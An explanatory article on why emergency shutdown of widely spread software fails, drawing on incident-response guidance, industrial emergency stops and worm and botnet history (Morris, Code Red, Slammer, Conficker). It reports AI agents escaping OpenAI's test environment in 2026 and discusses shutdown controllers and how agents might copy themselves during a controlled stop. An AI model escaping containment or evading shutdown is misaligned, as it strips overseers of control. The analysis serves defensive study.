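# Emergency shutdown of AI and other software spread across many networks: what has been tried and why it tends to fail

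## What it takes to stop a system that runs on many networks

Emergency shutdown of software means quickly stopping a running program because it is doing harm. This is easy on one computer, because someone can close the program or pull the plug. It is harder when copies of the program run on many machines with different owners, or when hospitals, banks and telephone networks depend on it. Network operators have faced this problem since at least 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. The problem arose again in July 2026, when AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps) left the test environment where the AI company OpenAI was running them.

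A kill switch is any mechanism meant to stop a system quickly on command. Software that runs on many networks usually has several partial kill switches, controlled by different people, each of which leaves some of the software running.

### The incident-response sequence

Security teams already have a standard procedure for harmful software, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as Special Publication 800-61. Its second revision, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), arranges the work as a cycle. In preparation, an organisation decides who may do what. In detection, staff notice a problem and work out which machines and accounts it has reached. Containment stops the harm from spreading, before anyone has removed the cause. Eradication removes every copy, foothold and stolen credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a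 system) that would let the incident restart. Recovery restores normal service, and a review afterwards feeds into the next round of preparation.

Containment often begins with isolation, which means cutting a system's connections to other systems, though the system may keep running. Isolation alone may not contain the damage. NIST describes a compromised computer on which a malicious program keeps sending a short test message to another machine. An incident handler disconnects the computer. When the next message gets no reply, the program overwrites or encrypts the whole disk.

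The third revision, published in April 2025, drops the cycle. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that when the old guide was written, incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two, so a dedicated team could handle them separately. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new revision spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect replace preparation, Detect covers detection, and Respond and Recover cover the rest. Organizations are meant to apply lessons as soon as anyone learns them. The revision also leaves out most of the practical instructions, because technical details change too fast for a fixed document. Containment, eradication and recovery remain as steps in the new scheme,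 so the old sequence still describes what a team does during an incident.

Nelson and colleagues want each organisation's policy to settle in advance who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. They suggest letting internet and cloud providers contain some attacks automatically, and warn that a team which looks only at the machines it already suspects may let an incident continue "indefinitely on other targets". This is good advice for an organisation with one chain of command. But handlers at different organisations who work on the same attack are "usually peers without authority over each other", so they can't order each other's machines to be shut down.

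### Replication and dependence

Replication can make software hard to remove because many copies run at once, and each can continue without the others. Similarly, if someone e-mails a document to fifty people, deleting the original does not remove the recipients' copies or any they have forwarded.

A system can also become hard to remove because of dependence, meaning that one system cannot work, or cannot be repaired, without another. A town can close the valve on its water main, but doing so cuts off water to the hospital and the fire brigade. Dependence can block repair too, as when the tools a locksmith needs to open the shop are locked inside it.

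Shutting down a replicated system can miss a copy, and shutting down a system that others depend on can take them down too. A trained AI model can pose both problems. Its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Other companies also build services that fail when the model's provider switches it off.

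Factory engineers faced the problem of dependent systems long before software engineers did. Under machinery requirements in a NIST report, the emergency stop in a linked installation must also stop equipment upstream and downstream if its continued running is dangerous. This presumably covers cases like a conveyor that keeps feeding a halted press. Someone in a factory can walk along the line and see which machines feed which, but few operators of large networks have an equally good map of what depends on what.

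### Control planes, routes and names

To stop software remotely, an operator has to get a command to it or to the machine it runs on. The systems operators use to command, configure and stop other systems are called the control plane. The term comes from routers, the devices that forward internet traffic. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, explains that a router's data plane moves packets according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud, the control plane launches, changes and deletes rented servers, and the data plane is the running servers themselves.

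Control planes are more complicated than data planes and fail more often, so AWS designs its services to keep running without them. AWS's *Static stability* explains that a rented server, once launched, doesn't need the control plane to keep running or even to reboot. Customers want this in an ordinary breakdown, but it hinders an emergency shutdown, because when the control plane fails, the servers keep running and the operator loses the command that deletes them. Locking the accounts may not work either, since AWS's *Appendix A* lists changing a password and creating a role as control-plane actions.

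Operators guard against this with out-of-band access, a way to reach equipment that does not use the network they are repairing or shutting down. It can be a modem on a separate telephone line or an engineer with a key to the room. NIST similarly recommends that response teams prepare ways to communicate with people that include meeting in person and using paper.

Machines also depend on two other mechanisms to find each other. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each network can reach. One network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and traffic for those addresses follows the chain back. If the network withdraws the announcement, routers elsewhere drop the route, usually within minutes, and traffic can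 no longer reach the machines at those addresses, even though they are still switched on.

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. Deleting a name cuts off programs that look it up, but only after a delay, because computers keep recent answers for a while. Deletion does not affect a program that already has the numerical address.

### Where a stop can act

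An operator can intervene at several levels, from a single program down to the electricity supply.

| Level | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Process (one running program) | The program, on that machine | Jobs it has started, scheduled restarts, copies elsewhere |
| Credential | Actions for which other systems demand that credential | The program itself, and whatever it can do with another credential or none |
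| Service endpoint (the address where users reach a service) | New requests through that address | Work already under way, and copies that answer at other addresses |
| Cloud region (a provider's group of data centres in one area) | Everything that runs there | Copies in other regions and at other providers |
| Network route | Traffic between the cut-off machines and the outside | Programs on those machines, and traffic among them |
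| Device | Everything on that machine until it starts again | Files on its disk, copies elsewhere |
| Electric power | Every machine on the supply, once any batteries and generators are off too | Files on disk, and effects that have already reached other systems |

At the process level, what a stopped agent leaves behind matters more than the table suggests. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), on testing AI agents, notes that saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations can affect other programs after the agent has stopped. It proposes a shutdown controller that uses a record of everything the agent has set in motion to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Agents must have no way to alter the record or the controller. If the record is incomplete, the controller cannot identify all the affected work and may interrupt unrelated tasks. It can stop only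 what the evaluator still controls, so it cannot stop an agent that has already escaped.

Withdrawing a credential works even on a program that nobody can locate, provided the program needs other systems to accept the credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and permissions. The withdrawal has to be thorough, because an organisation that fails to deprovision an agent properly leaves a lasting backdoor.

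The way providers build clouds makes it harder to stop a service that runs in several regions. AWS treats its regions as isolation boundaries, and *Fault tolerance and fault isolation* (AWS, 2022) describes the aim as keeping a failure in one part from spreading to the next. A deliberate stop doesn't spread either, so a customer who has copied a service into three regions for safety has to stop it three times.

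Cutting the electric power stops the machines on that supply. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of interrupting AI systems, puts this last among six places to intervene and notes its drawbacks: it may corrupt logs, the switch belongs to the utility or the data centre, and external effects remain, such as a payment already sent. The six places are not a complete list or a sequence, and *The Law of Stop* adds another from the OpenAI incident, the channel through which the agents communicated.

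Nobody seems to have settled the right order for the shutdown steps, and a bad order can do damage. Cutting the power first may destroy the logs that would have led to the other copies. An operator who withdraws the network route first loses the connection needed to stop the programs behind it, unless they have out-of-band access.

### Safe states and the emergency stop

All of this assumes that it is good for the system to be stopped. Engineers call a condition in which a system can be left without causing harm a "safe state", and turning some systems off does not put them in one.

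Factory machinery has the most developed rules here. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen summarises in a technical note, Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013):

- Category 0 cuts the energy supply at once, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it.
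- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

One person must be able to trigger an emergency stop by hand, without instructions. The stop overrides every other function, and resetting it must not restart the machine. It is normally a Category 0 or 1 stop, chosen through a risk assessment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, mentions an exception for machines where keeping the power on prevents further hazards, such as the release of a load, and the control system monitors the standstill. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015) describes a stop that acts as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks", but these two requirements can conflict.

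*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a walking two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is standing still and balanced, which takes power and a working control program. The team, at Siemens, built a safety system around such a robot from certified industrial parts. Established methods could account for the steps until the stop command left the safety controller, but they could not certify what the robot did next, because that depended on its own balancing software.

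An aircraft in flight has the same difficulty. Its safe state is on the ground, and the crew needs working controls to get there. A power grid has no comparable safe state. Generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, so operators must keep balancing the grid even if they lose their control systems. If they shut off the supply instead, water pumps and hospitals lose power, and eventually so do the telephone networks that repair crews use. Restarting the grid piece by piece can take hours or days.

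Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act calls for a stop procedure that lets a high-risk AI system halt "in a safe state". *ARC-2* (2026) reads this as a rejection of unconditional immediate deactivation, and proposes stopping in stages. The system would first slow down and lose autonomy, then continue its current action to a safe intermediate point, such as having a patient back in a supported position. If nobody could take over in time, it would make a controlled stop. If it breached a hard safety limit, its power would still be cut immediately.

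In ordinary software, killing a payment program halfway through a transfer resembles Category 0. Refusing new transfers and finishing the open ones resembles Category 1, and does much less damage to the accounts. But a controlled stop gives the program more time to run and relies on it to work as intended during that time. This is usually fine for a program that has merely broken down, but a program that an attacker controls, or an agent that is itself the problem, may use the time to copy itself somewhere else.

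### Three conditions for success

A shutdown across many networks succeeds if operators find every copy of the software and can reach them all faster than it spreads, and if the people who rely on it can tolerate the loss of service. Finding every copy is hard, and Nelson and colleagues call judging the size of an incident one of the most challenging parts of the response.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose that 500 copies are running, that each makes one new copy every ten hours on average, and that a response team can clean 100 machines an hour. The copies initially add about 50 an hour while the team removes 100, so the team clears them all in about seven hours. At 1,000 copies, growth is 100 an hour and the same team only keeps pace. Left alone, 500 copies grow to 1,000 in about seven hours, so the team can clear them all only if it starts within that time.

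Missed copies can defeat a shutdown even when the system cannot spread. If there are 500 copies and operators stop each one with probability 0.99, the expected number of survivors is 500 × 0.01 = 5. The chance that none survives is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the operators will almost certainly fail to stop the system. For an even chance of complete success, they could miss only about one copy in 720, and for a 99% chance, about one in 50,000. If the five survivors can multiply after all, they will number 500 again in fewer than seven doublings.

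If a second attempt again has a 99% chance of stopping each surviving copy, the probability that none is left rises to about 95%. This figure, like the rest of the example, assumes independence, meaning that what happens to one copy has no bearing on what happens to another, or on the next attempt. But real failures often share a cause. If the first attempt missed a machine because it was on nobody's list, the second will probably miss it too.

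Shared causes can also help the operators. Suppose all 500 copies need the same revocable key to do anything, and revoking it works with probability 0.99. Either every copy loses access or none does. The expected number of copies left running is still five, because there is a 1% chance that all 500 continue, but the chance of stopping every copy rises from 0.7% to 99%. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes such a scheme for AI agents, in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of any agents to which the first agent has delegated its authority. A copied credential also stops working, but only once the other party to the transaction has received notice of the revocation.

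The advantage shrinks once some copies gain access by other means. If ten of the 500 have obtained their own keys, operators must revoke the shared key and then stop those ten one at a time, and the chance of stopping all 500 drops to about 90%. With 100 such copies, it drops to about 36%.

One precaution is to add a second, separate way of stopping the system. If each method fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Safety engineers distrust that figure because failures can share a cause. Ding and colleagues use a cross-check for duplicated safety parts in which the conservative assumption is that 10% of dangerous failures have a common cause. Applying that assumption to the two shutdown methods, only as an illustration, makes joint failure about eleven times as likely, or roughly once in 900 attempts. Two methods that both run through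 the same control plane would fail together more often than that.

The third condition also matters when programs share a key, because revoking the key stops every legitimate program that uses it. If those programs run pharmacies or dispatch ambulances, the operators may have good reason not to revoke the key, even though doing so would work.

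## 1988 to 2004: disconnecting networks to stop worms

On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a self-copying program onto the internet, apparently from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By the next morning, it was running on computers at most large American research centres. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers. The program is now called the Morris worm, after Robert T. Morris, the Cornell student whom the *New York Times* named as its author that week.

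*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains how the worm worked. It could infect two kinds of computer, both running the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. It got in through flaws in sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail, and in finger, which looks up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used lists of machines that let in each other's users without a password. It did not destroy files, but it could infect the same machine repeatedly, and the copies used up processing time until some machines could do nothing else.

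The worm contained a crude stop mechanism. When two copies were running on one machine, one was supposed to set a variable called "pleasequit" and exit. But one copy in seven never checked for others, and the rest did not quit until they had spent a long time guessing passwords. Responders tried to use the variable against the worm, but *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that this did not work. Spafford found nothing in the code that could have halted the spread as a whole.

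### The disconnections of November 1988

Nobody could command the worm, so many sites cut their connections. According to *Spreading a Virus*, a press article from 1988, NASA's Ames Research Center cut off all communication with outside researchers at midnight, which stranded 52,000 computer users. Bellcore, the telephone companies' research laboratory, quickly shut computers down. The University of California at Berkeley cut off most of its machines but set a trap to capture and study the worm. At SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines at midday on 3 November. Between a third and a half of those machines turned out to be infected, so at least half were healthy.

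The largest cut came at 11:30 that morning, when the Defense Communications Agency closed the mailbridges, the gateways between the Defense Department's research network, Arpanet, and its unclassified military network, Milnet. The worm had been spreading for about eighteen hours. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, records infections on Milnet anyway. The agency reopened the gateways at 11:00 the next day.

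Disconnecting worked in the short run, but GAO and Spafford both found that it got in the way of the repair. The people who understood the worm were sending out their findings by e-mail and on network bulletin boards, and a site that had left the network could not receive them. Spafford's log, in Eastern time, shows how badly information travelled on 3 November:

| Message | Sent | What happened to it |
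|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning with three ways to stop the worm | 03:34 | Did not get through for well over 24 hours |
| Berkeley researcher's account of the finger attack | 08:07 | Colleagues did not read it for more than 12 hours |
| Spafford's forwarded warning | 08:18 | Reached the University of Maryland at 21:00 |
| Purdue University's account of the finger attack | After 18:00 | A mail error stopped it from leaving Purdue |
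| Berkeley's new repairs for both flaws | 19:19 | Arrived corrupted, and many sites had to wait until the next day |

The first message came from Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris, the worm's author, had telephoned. Morris was apparently trying to get instructions for stopping the worm to the people who needed them, but the instructions took a day to get through on the same network that had carried the worm in minutes.

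Disconnection was only part of the reason information spread slowly. Spafford blames overloaded machines and networks for the delay to Sudduth's warning, and he could not read his own mail that morning because the worm had overloaded Purdue's computers. At 14:50, Purdue staff found that the worm was reinfecting machines on which they had already repaired sendmail, because it could still get in through finger. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over twelve hours that the sendmail repair was not enough, but had not published this. Nobody measured how much of the delay came from the quarantine and how much from the worm, but a telephone list would have helped a site in either case.

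Administrators could also block the worm without disconnecting their machines. Purdue staff noticed that the worm needed to create a file named "sh" in a certain temporary directory. If a directory with that name already existed, the infection failed. Creating one took a single short command, but administrators had to hear about the method first.

### Recovery, and how many machines there were

Reynolds reports that most computers were free of the worm 48 to 72 hours after it appeared. By 8 November, less than a week after the worm's release, most machines were back on the internet. Spafford reports that some sites were still disconnected after more than three weeks because of doubts about their security. According to Reynolds, a few left the internet for good. Monitoring equipment kept recording infection attempts, apparently from surviving copies, until early December, so eradication took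 about a month.

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is poorly supported. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to all 60,000 machines on the internet. MIT may not have been typical, since the worm could infect only certain kinds of computer and the proportion of those computers varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's remark that the worm affected less than 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. No organisation was responsible for counting infected machines, so nobody had a list to check whether the worm was gone.

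Estimates of the cost are even rougher. The Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. Ames estimated its loss at $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory estimated $100,000, mostly in staff time.

### A centre with no power to order a stop

On 8 November, about 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, to review the response. They concluded that a group of Unix experts who knew each other, rather than any formal mechanism, had stopped the worm. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, MIT's account of the incident, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) ask whom to call at three in the morning to reach the manager of another university's network. The attendees recommended a permanent crisis centre.

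The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, later known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates this to mid-November, but Spafford writes that DARPA acted only after a second incident on 29 November, when an intruder broke into a Milnet machine from Arpanet and the authorities cut the links between the two networks again. The Defense Communications Agency tried to pass off this cut as a "test", which led to two days of rumour.

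CERT started with five people and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend that a site disconnect or install a repair, but it had no authority to require either. GAO wanted a stronger body to set security policy for the whole internet, because each of its more than 500 networks ran itself. Such a body would have helped with the confusion of 1988, but not much with speed, which became the main difficulty when worms began to spread faster.

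### Code Red and the growth equation

On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red began attacking computers that ran Microsoft's web server software. It infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. But owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most of the machines, and thousands were still vulnerable six weeks later.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), asked how fast and how widely the internet would have to react to contain a worm like this. They started from a standard equation for the spread of disease:

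di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected at time t, and 1 − i is the fraction it has yet to reach. β is the contact rate, the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The solution is

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. This is logistic growth. Early on, almost every vulnerable machine is still clean, so the number of infections doubles at regular intervals. Later the worm wastes more and more of its attempts on machines it already has, and growth tails off.

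For a worm that tries addresses at random, β = rN/2^32, where r is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, was the number of possible internet addresses at the time. With Moore and colleagues' values for Code Red, 10 probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, β is about 3 an hour. Each copy finds a new victim every 20 minutes on average, and the number of infected machines doubles every 14 minutes.

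These values probably make the modeled worm spread faster than Code Red did. They imply a peak of about 4,500 new infections a minute, more than twice what observers measured. One likely reason is that the model treats every probe that reaches a vulnerable machine as an instant infection. The reaction times that follow are therefore probably somewhat shorter than Code Red required, but not shorter than later worms required.

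### Blocking addresses and blocking content

Moore and colleagues simulated two kinds of defence, first under ideal conditions in which every clean machine took part. In address blocking, machines receive a list of infected machines and ignore traffic from them. In content filtering, they receive a signature, which is data that identifies the worm, and discard traffic that contains it. The reaction time runs from an infection until the defence takes effect, and includes detecting the infection and distributing the list or signature. They ran each case at least 100 times and counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95% of runs, the worm had infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They chose 24 hours as the minimum time specialists would need to produce and distribute a cure.

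Address blocking contained the simulated Code Red only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, which is how long a copy of the worm needs to find its next victim. Each newly infected machine can spread the worm until its own address is added to the blocklist. If that takes less than 20 minutes, each copy produces fewer than one successor on average, and the outbreak dies out.

With content filtering, defenders had about two hours to respond. One signature covers every copy of the worm, including future ones, so the worm spreads freely until the filter is ready and then stops. If it starts on only a few machines, it grows roughly 400-fold in two hours but still infects fewer than 1% of the 360,000 machines. Revoking a key that all copies share also works on every copy at once, so defenders don't have to find them one by one.

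The deadlines for address blocking and content filtering shrink as worms get faster. At 100 probes a second, address blocking has to react within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18 minutes to limit the worm to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering has to react within about 2 minutes. People can't agree on a response that quickly, so Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and filtering would have to be automatic.

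An automated response to a false alarm would cut off healthy machines or block legitimate traffic everywhere at once. Content filtering also fails against a worm that keeps changing its code. In the worst case, every copy needs its own signature, and filtering works no better than blocking a list of addresses.

Another option is to slow the worm down. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal for every computer to limit how often it contacts machines it has not contacted before. Universal adoption could slow a worm by up to ten times without bothering most legitimate users. The worm would still spread exponentially, but growth that took two minutes could take twenty. Every computer would need the limit, because an infected machine without it would spread the worm at full speed.

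### How much of the internet has to filter

Moore and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case than the ideal one. They took a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak and placed 338,652 of the machines that had caught the worm in the 6,378 networks they belonged to. They then gave filters to only some of the networks, with a two-hour reaction time.

The choice of which networks had the filters mattered a great deal. With filters around the customers of 75% of all networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. With filters at only the 20 best-connected internet providers, it reached a minority, and with 40 providers it reached less than 5%. Large providers carry traffic between other people's networks, so a filter there protects machines on both sides that have no defence of their own. The top 40 were on 98.2% of the paths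 between pairs of vulnerable machines, though this figure ignores how much traffic each path carries.

The 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks and 98.9% of the paths between individual machines. But even if they reacted in less than a second, they could not keep infections below 18% against a faster worm that sent 100 probes a second.

A rough calculation shows why. If 1.1% of paths are open, a worm that sends 100 probes a second spreads like an unfiltered worm that sends 1.1. It doubles about every two hours, or eleven times in a day, which turns one infected machine into roughly 2,000. The calculation assumes the open paths are spread evenly. The simulation, which used the real map and started with the machines already infected when the filters came on, gave a worse result.

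The same arithmetic explains why one well-isolated network does not stop an outbreak. The average network in the study had 53 vulnerable machines. If it disconnects in time, those 53 are safe, but for the rest of the internet N and β each fall by only about one part in 6,400, so the worm's doubling time grows by a fraction of a second. When half of all networks, more than 5,000, filtered at their customers' edge, they did less to contain the worm than 100 large providers did.

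### What isolation did for the sites that used it

Sites that disconnected in 1988 were trying to protect themselves, not the whole internet, and they often succeeded. Berkeley and Bellcore contained the worm quickly by cutting machines off or shutting them down. Moore and colleagues found that improvised blocking in 2001 gave some protection to parts of the internet, although it did not stop Code Red. An administrator who sees a worm coming and has no fix to install has good reason to disconnect, regardless of what other sites do.

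What a site lost by disconnecting depended on how it used its connection. Ames's researchers lost outside access. In 2001, the simplest way to block Code Red was to refuse all incoming web traffic, but this also took the organisation's own website offline. Some routers could instead block only traffic containing the worm's text, which let ordinary visitors through. In 1988, many sites left only one or two machines connected to receive news and watch the worm, which probably helped their recovery more than complete isolation would have.

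According to Reynolds's summary, Eichin and Rochlis thought instead that defences belonged on the individual computers and not in the network, which had done its job perfectly by delivering what the worm sent. They also warned that the cure should not be worse than the disease. For the long run they were surely right about where the flaws were, since a repaired machine is safe even if the machines around it are infected. But Code Red's sixteen days show how long it takes to repair machines one by one, and a filter in the network can at least act in the meantime.

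### Slammer

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. By the usual account, the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds and eventually reached at least 75,000. At that initial rate, growing from one machine to 75,000 would take a little over 16 doublings, or about 2 minutes 20 seconds.

The real outbreak took longer because growth did not stay exponential. Logistic growth slows as uninfected machines run out, but Slammer also ran short of bandwidth, the capacity of the connections it used. The whole worm fitted into one small packet, and a copy could send packets to new addresses without waiting for replies, so each infected machine transmitted as fast as its connection allowed. Soon the copies were filling the same links and crowding out each other's packets, so r, which is a constant in the equation, fell as the worm spread.

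The early figures and the growth model give a rough deadline for stopping the worm. Each copy found a new victim about every 12 seconds, so address blocking would have had to work within that time. Content filtering, if applied everywhere at once, would have had to start within about 80 seconds, before the worm passed 1% of the 75,000 machines. A site can meet such a deadline only by blocking unneeded traffic before an outbreak starts.

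Slammer also put cash machines out of service and took down computer systems at emergency call centres. The worm could stop a cash machine without infecting it, by flooding the network between the machine and the bank. Disconnecting the bank would also have stopped the machines, because they need that network to check customers' balances.

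## From 2008: botnet takedowns and national internet shutdowns

Slammer needed no further instructions after its release, but by 2008 many criminals preferred programs they could keep sending instructions to. A botnet is a collection of infected computers that one controller operates remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. The controller can make them send spam, install other malicious programs or flood a website with traffic.

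The infected machines, or bots, usually contact a server from time to time to collect instructions or new code. Defenders target this server so that they don't have to find the bots one by one. If they cut it off or replace it with their own, the programs on the bots keep running, but the controller can no longer send them new instructions.

Piscitello (2010) recalls in *Conficker Summary and Review* that some malware writers put their server's numerical address into the program, which gave researchers a fixed target to block. Domain names worked better because controllers could point a name at a new server. When defenders began taking away the names too, malware writers gave their bots a formula that generates a new list of names every day. The controller runs the same formula, registers one of the upcoming names and waits for the bots to connect.

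Defenders can run the formula as well. In late 2008, the authorities shut down the servers that a large spam botnet called Srizbi used at a hosting company. The security firm FireEye then registered the names that the bots would try next. This kept the controllers out for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to keep registering names, and the controllers regained the botnet.

### Conficker's daily list of names

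Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw it used. By late December, it had infected an estimated 1 to 1.5 million computers. Each infected computer generated 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains (endings such as .com) and tried to reach them every three hours. A second version, released on 29 December, also spread on USB sticks and added three country or territory endings, including China's .cn.

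Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could predict the names as early as the author could. Support Intelligence, a security company, began registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money. It pointed them at sinkholes, servers that record which machines contact them and send nothing back. This was too much work for one company, and on 3 February 2009 the registries (the organisations that run top-level domains) for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names themselves. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names worldwide, waived its fees, and China's registry joined after a public holiday. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every name for the next ten days.

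The author reacted within days. A variant found on 16 February could receive updates without looking up any name. A major rewrite, usually called Conficker C, followed. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), machines with this version would generate 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains, starting on 1 April. Each machine would try only 500 of them. The rewrite also let infected machines find each other and pass updates directly. This arrangement, known as peer-to-peer, needs neither a server nor a name.

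The older copies could collect the new version at any of their 250 daily domain names. Some did so on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March, members of the group failed to register names they should have had on their lists, and more machines upgraded, nearly a million in all. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 members, attributes these failures mainly to human error. Most members were volunteers, many with full-time jobs elsewhere, and the strategy required them to be nearly perfect. Each older copy worked through its whole list, so a single missed name could let the new version reach every such copy that was online that day.

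### Asking a hundred registries for help

The group had less than three weeks to prepare for 1 April, and it now needed help from the registries of more than 100 countries and territories. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. It also could not give them orders, because country registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, as a member of the working group explained in SecurityWeek.

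A few registries replied that blocking the names would break their national law, and others wanted a court order first. Conficker produced a new list every day, so even a one-day wait for a court could undermine the response, Piscitello notes. The names also needed checking, because the formula sometimes produced names that somebody already owned. On 13 March, infected machines were due to contact an address that belonged to Southwest Airlines. They might have swamped its website if the airline had not redirected the address to a sinkhole. Blocking was a lot of work even for willing registries. Shortly before 1 April, a spokeswoman for Afilias, which ran .info and about a dozen country domains, said in the news article *Conficker* that the company had already blocked more than 300,000 names.

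Accounts differ on how many registries took part. The Rendon Group reports that the vast majority cooperated and that the working group blocked every name on 1 April. Van Roste's *Conficker Survey* (2009) found in June that only 32% of the country registries surveyed had blocked the names or registered them for researchers. Zeigast's *Conficker Sinkhole*, a set of slides from an organisation that helped run the effort, claims only "some success" in containing version C. The more modest accounts are probably nearer the truth, because the Rendon Group relied on members of the working group, who also reviewed its draft.

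Little happened on 1 April, but that was a weak test of the blocking, because the author doesn't seem to have tried anything. About a week later, the author sent the version C machines a spam program and fake antivirus software, which deleted itself on 3 May. Blocking names could not have prevented the delivery, because it went through the peer-to-peer channel.

### What the working group achieved

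The members thought their biggest success was keeping the author from regaining control of the machines with the older versions, and their biggest failure was not getting those machines cleaned up. A year after Conficker's release, between five and thirteen million computers still carried one of the older versions. Members described the cleanup with phrases such as "absolute failure", though one thought the group should never have taken on an impossible task.

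It isn't certain how much of the success was due to the group's blocking. The Rendon Group also considers that press attention may have scared off the botnet's author, or that the author may have been waiting for a buyer. The one known use of the botnet looked like a short rental to other criminals. Still, the author used the gap left by the names missed in March, which is decent evidence that the blocking mattered.

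In incident-response terms, this was containment without eradication. The group had to keep blocking domain names for as long as the infected machines existed, and several members mentioned exhaustion. Some country registries later stopped helping with version C, partly because of the cost.

Millions of infected machines contacted the group's sinkholes every day, but the group did not send them a program to remove the worm. One obstacle was that Conficker accepted new code only if it had a digital signature made with its author's secret key. Without that key, the group could block the author's commands to the machines but not issue its own.

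### WannaCry and Emotet

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world on 12 May 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. Before doing any damage, each new copy tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name, and it quit if it got an answer. Nobody owned the name until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered it that afternoon to study the infections. He found out only afterwards that he had halted most new ones.

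One registration worked everywhere because every copy made the same check and the author could not quickly change copies already released. But it could not restore files that the worm had already encrypted. The check also meant that the usual advice to isolate could do harm. If a site disconnected from the internet with an infected machine inside, or blocked the name as suspicious, the check failed and the worm carried on. Variants without the check soon appeared.

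Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. In January 2021, police forces from several countries took over its servers, so the bots began connecting to servers that the police controlled. That April, German police used these connections to send out a file that removed Emotet from infected machines. This went further than the Conficker sinkholes because the police could send something that the bots would run.

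Emotet nevertheless came back in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines that TrickBot had already infected. The uninstaller had removed copies of Emotet, but criminals still had ways to reinstall it and people with the skill to rebuild it.

In each case, a single action could reach copies that nobody had located, because the copies connected to infrastructure that defenders had taken over. As with a shared key, the action can't reach copies that have another source, such as Conficker's peer-to-peer channel.

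### Egypt, January 2011

Governments have also cut whole countries off from the internet. They mostly do this to stop people from communicating, not to stop software, but these shutdowns are the closest thing to a full-scale test of isolating a country's computers. Unlike the working group, a government may not have to rely on persuasion, since it can give orders to the networks on its territory.

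Egypt was well placed to shut down its internet because it had a handful of large providers, and most of its undersea cable connections ran to one exchange building controlled by the state telecommunications company. On the evening of 27 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the government ordered a complete shutdown. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2011) used records of BGP route announcements to reconstruct what happened next. The times are in GMT, two hours behind Egypt.

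| Time | Egyptian address blocks announced to the world |
|---|---|
| 27 January, 20:00 | 2,928 visible |
| 20:24 | The first 15 disappear, all from one provider |
| Before 22:12 | 236 gone |
| 22:12 to about 22:34 | Roughly 2,500 more disappear |
| 23:30 | 176 still visible |
| 31 January, 20:46 | One provider's 83 blocks, untouched until then, disappear almost at once |
| 2 February, 09:29 | The first blocks return |
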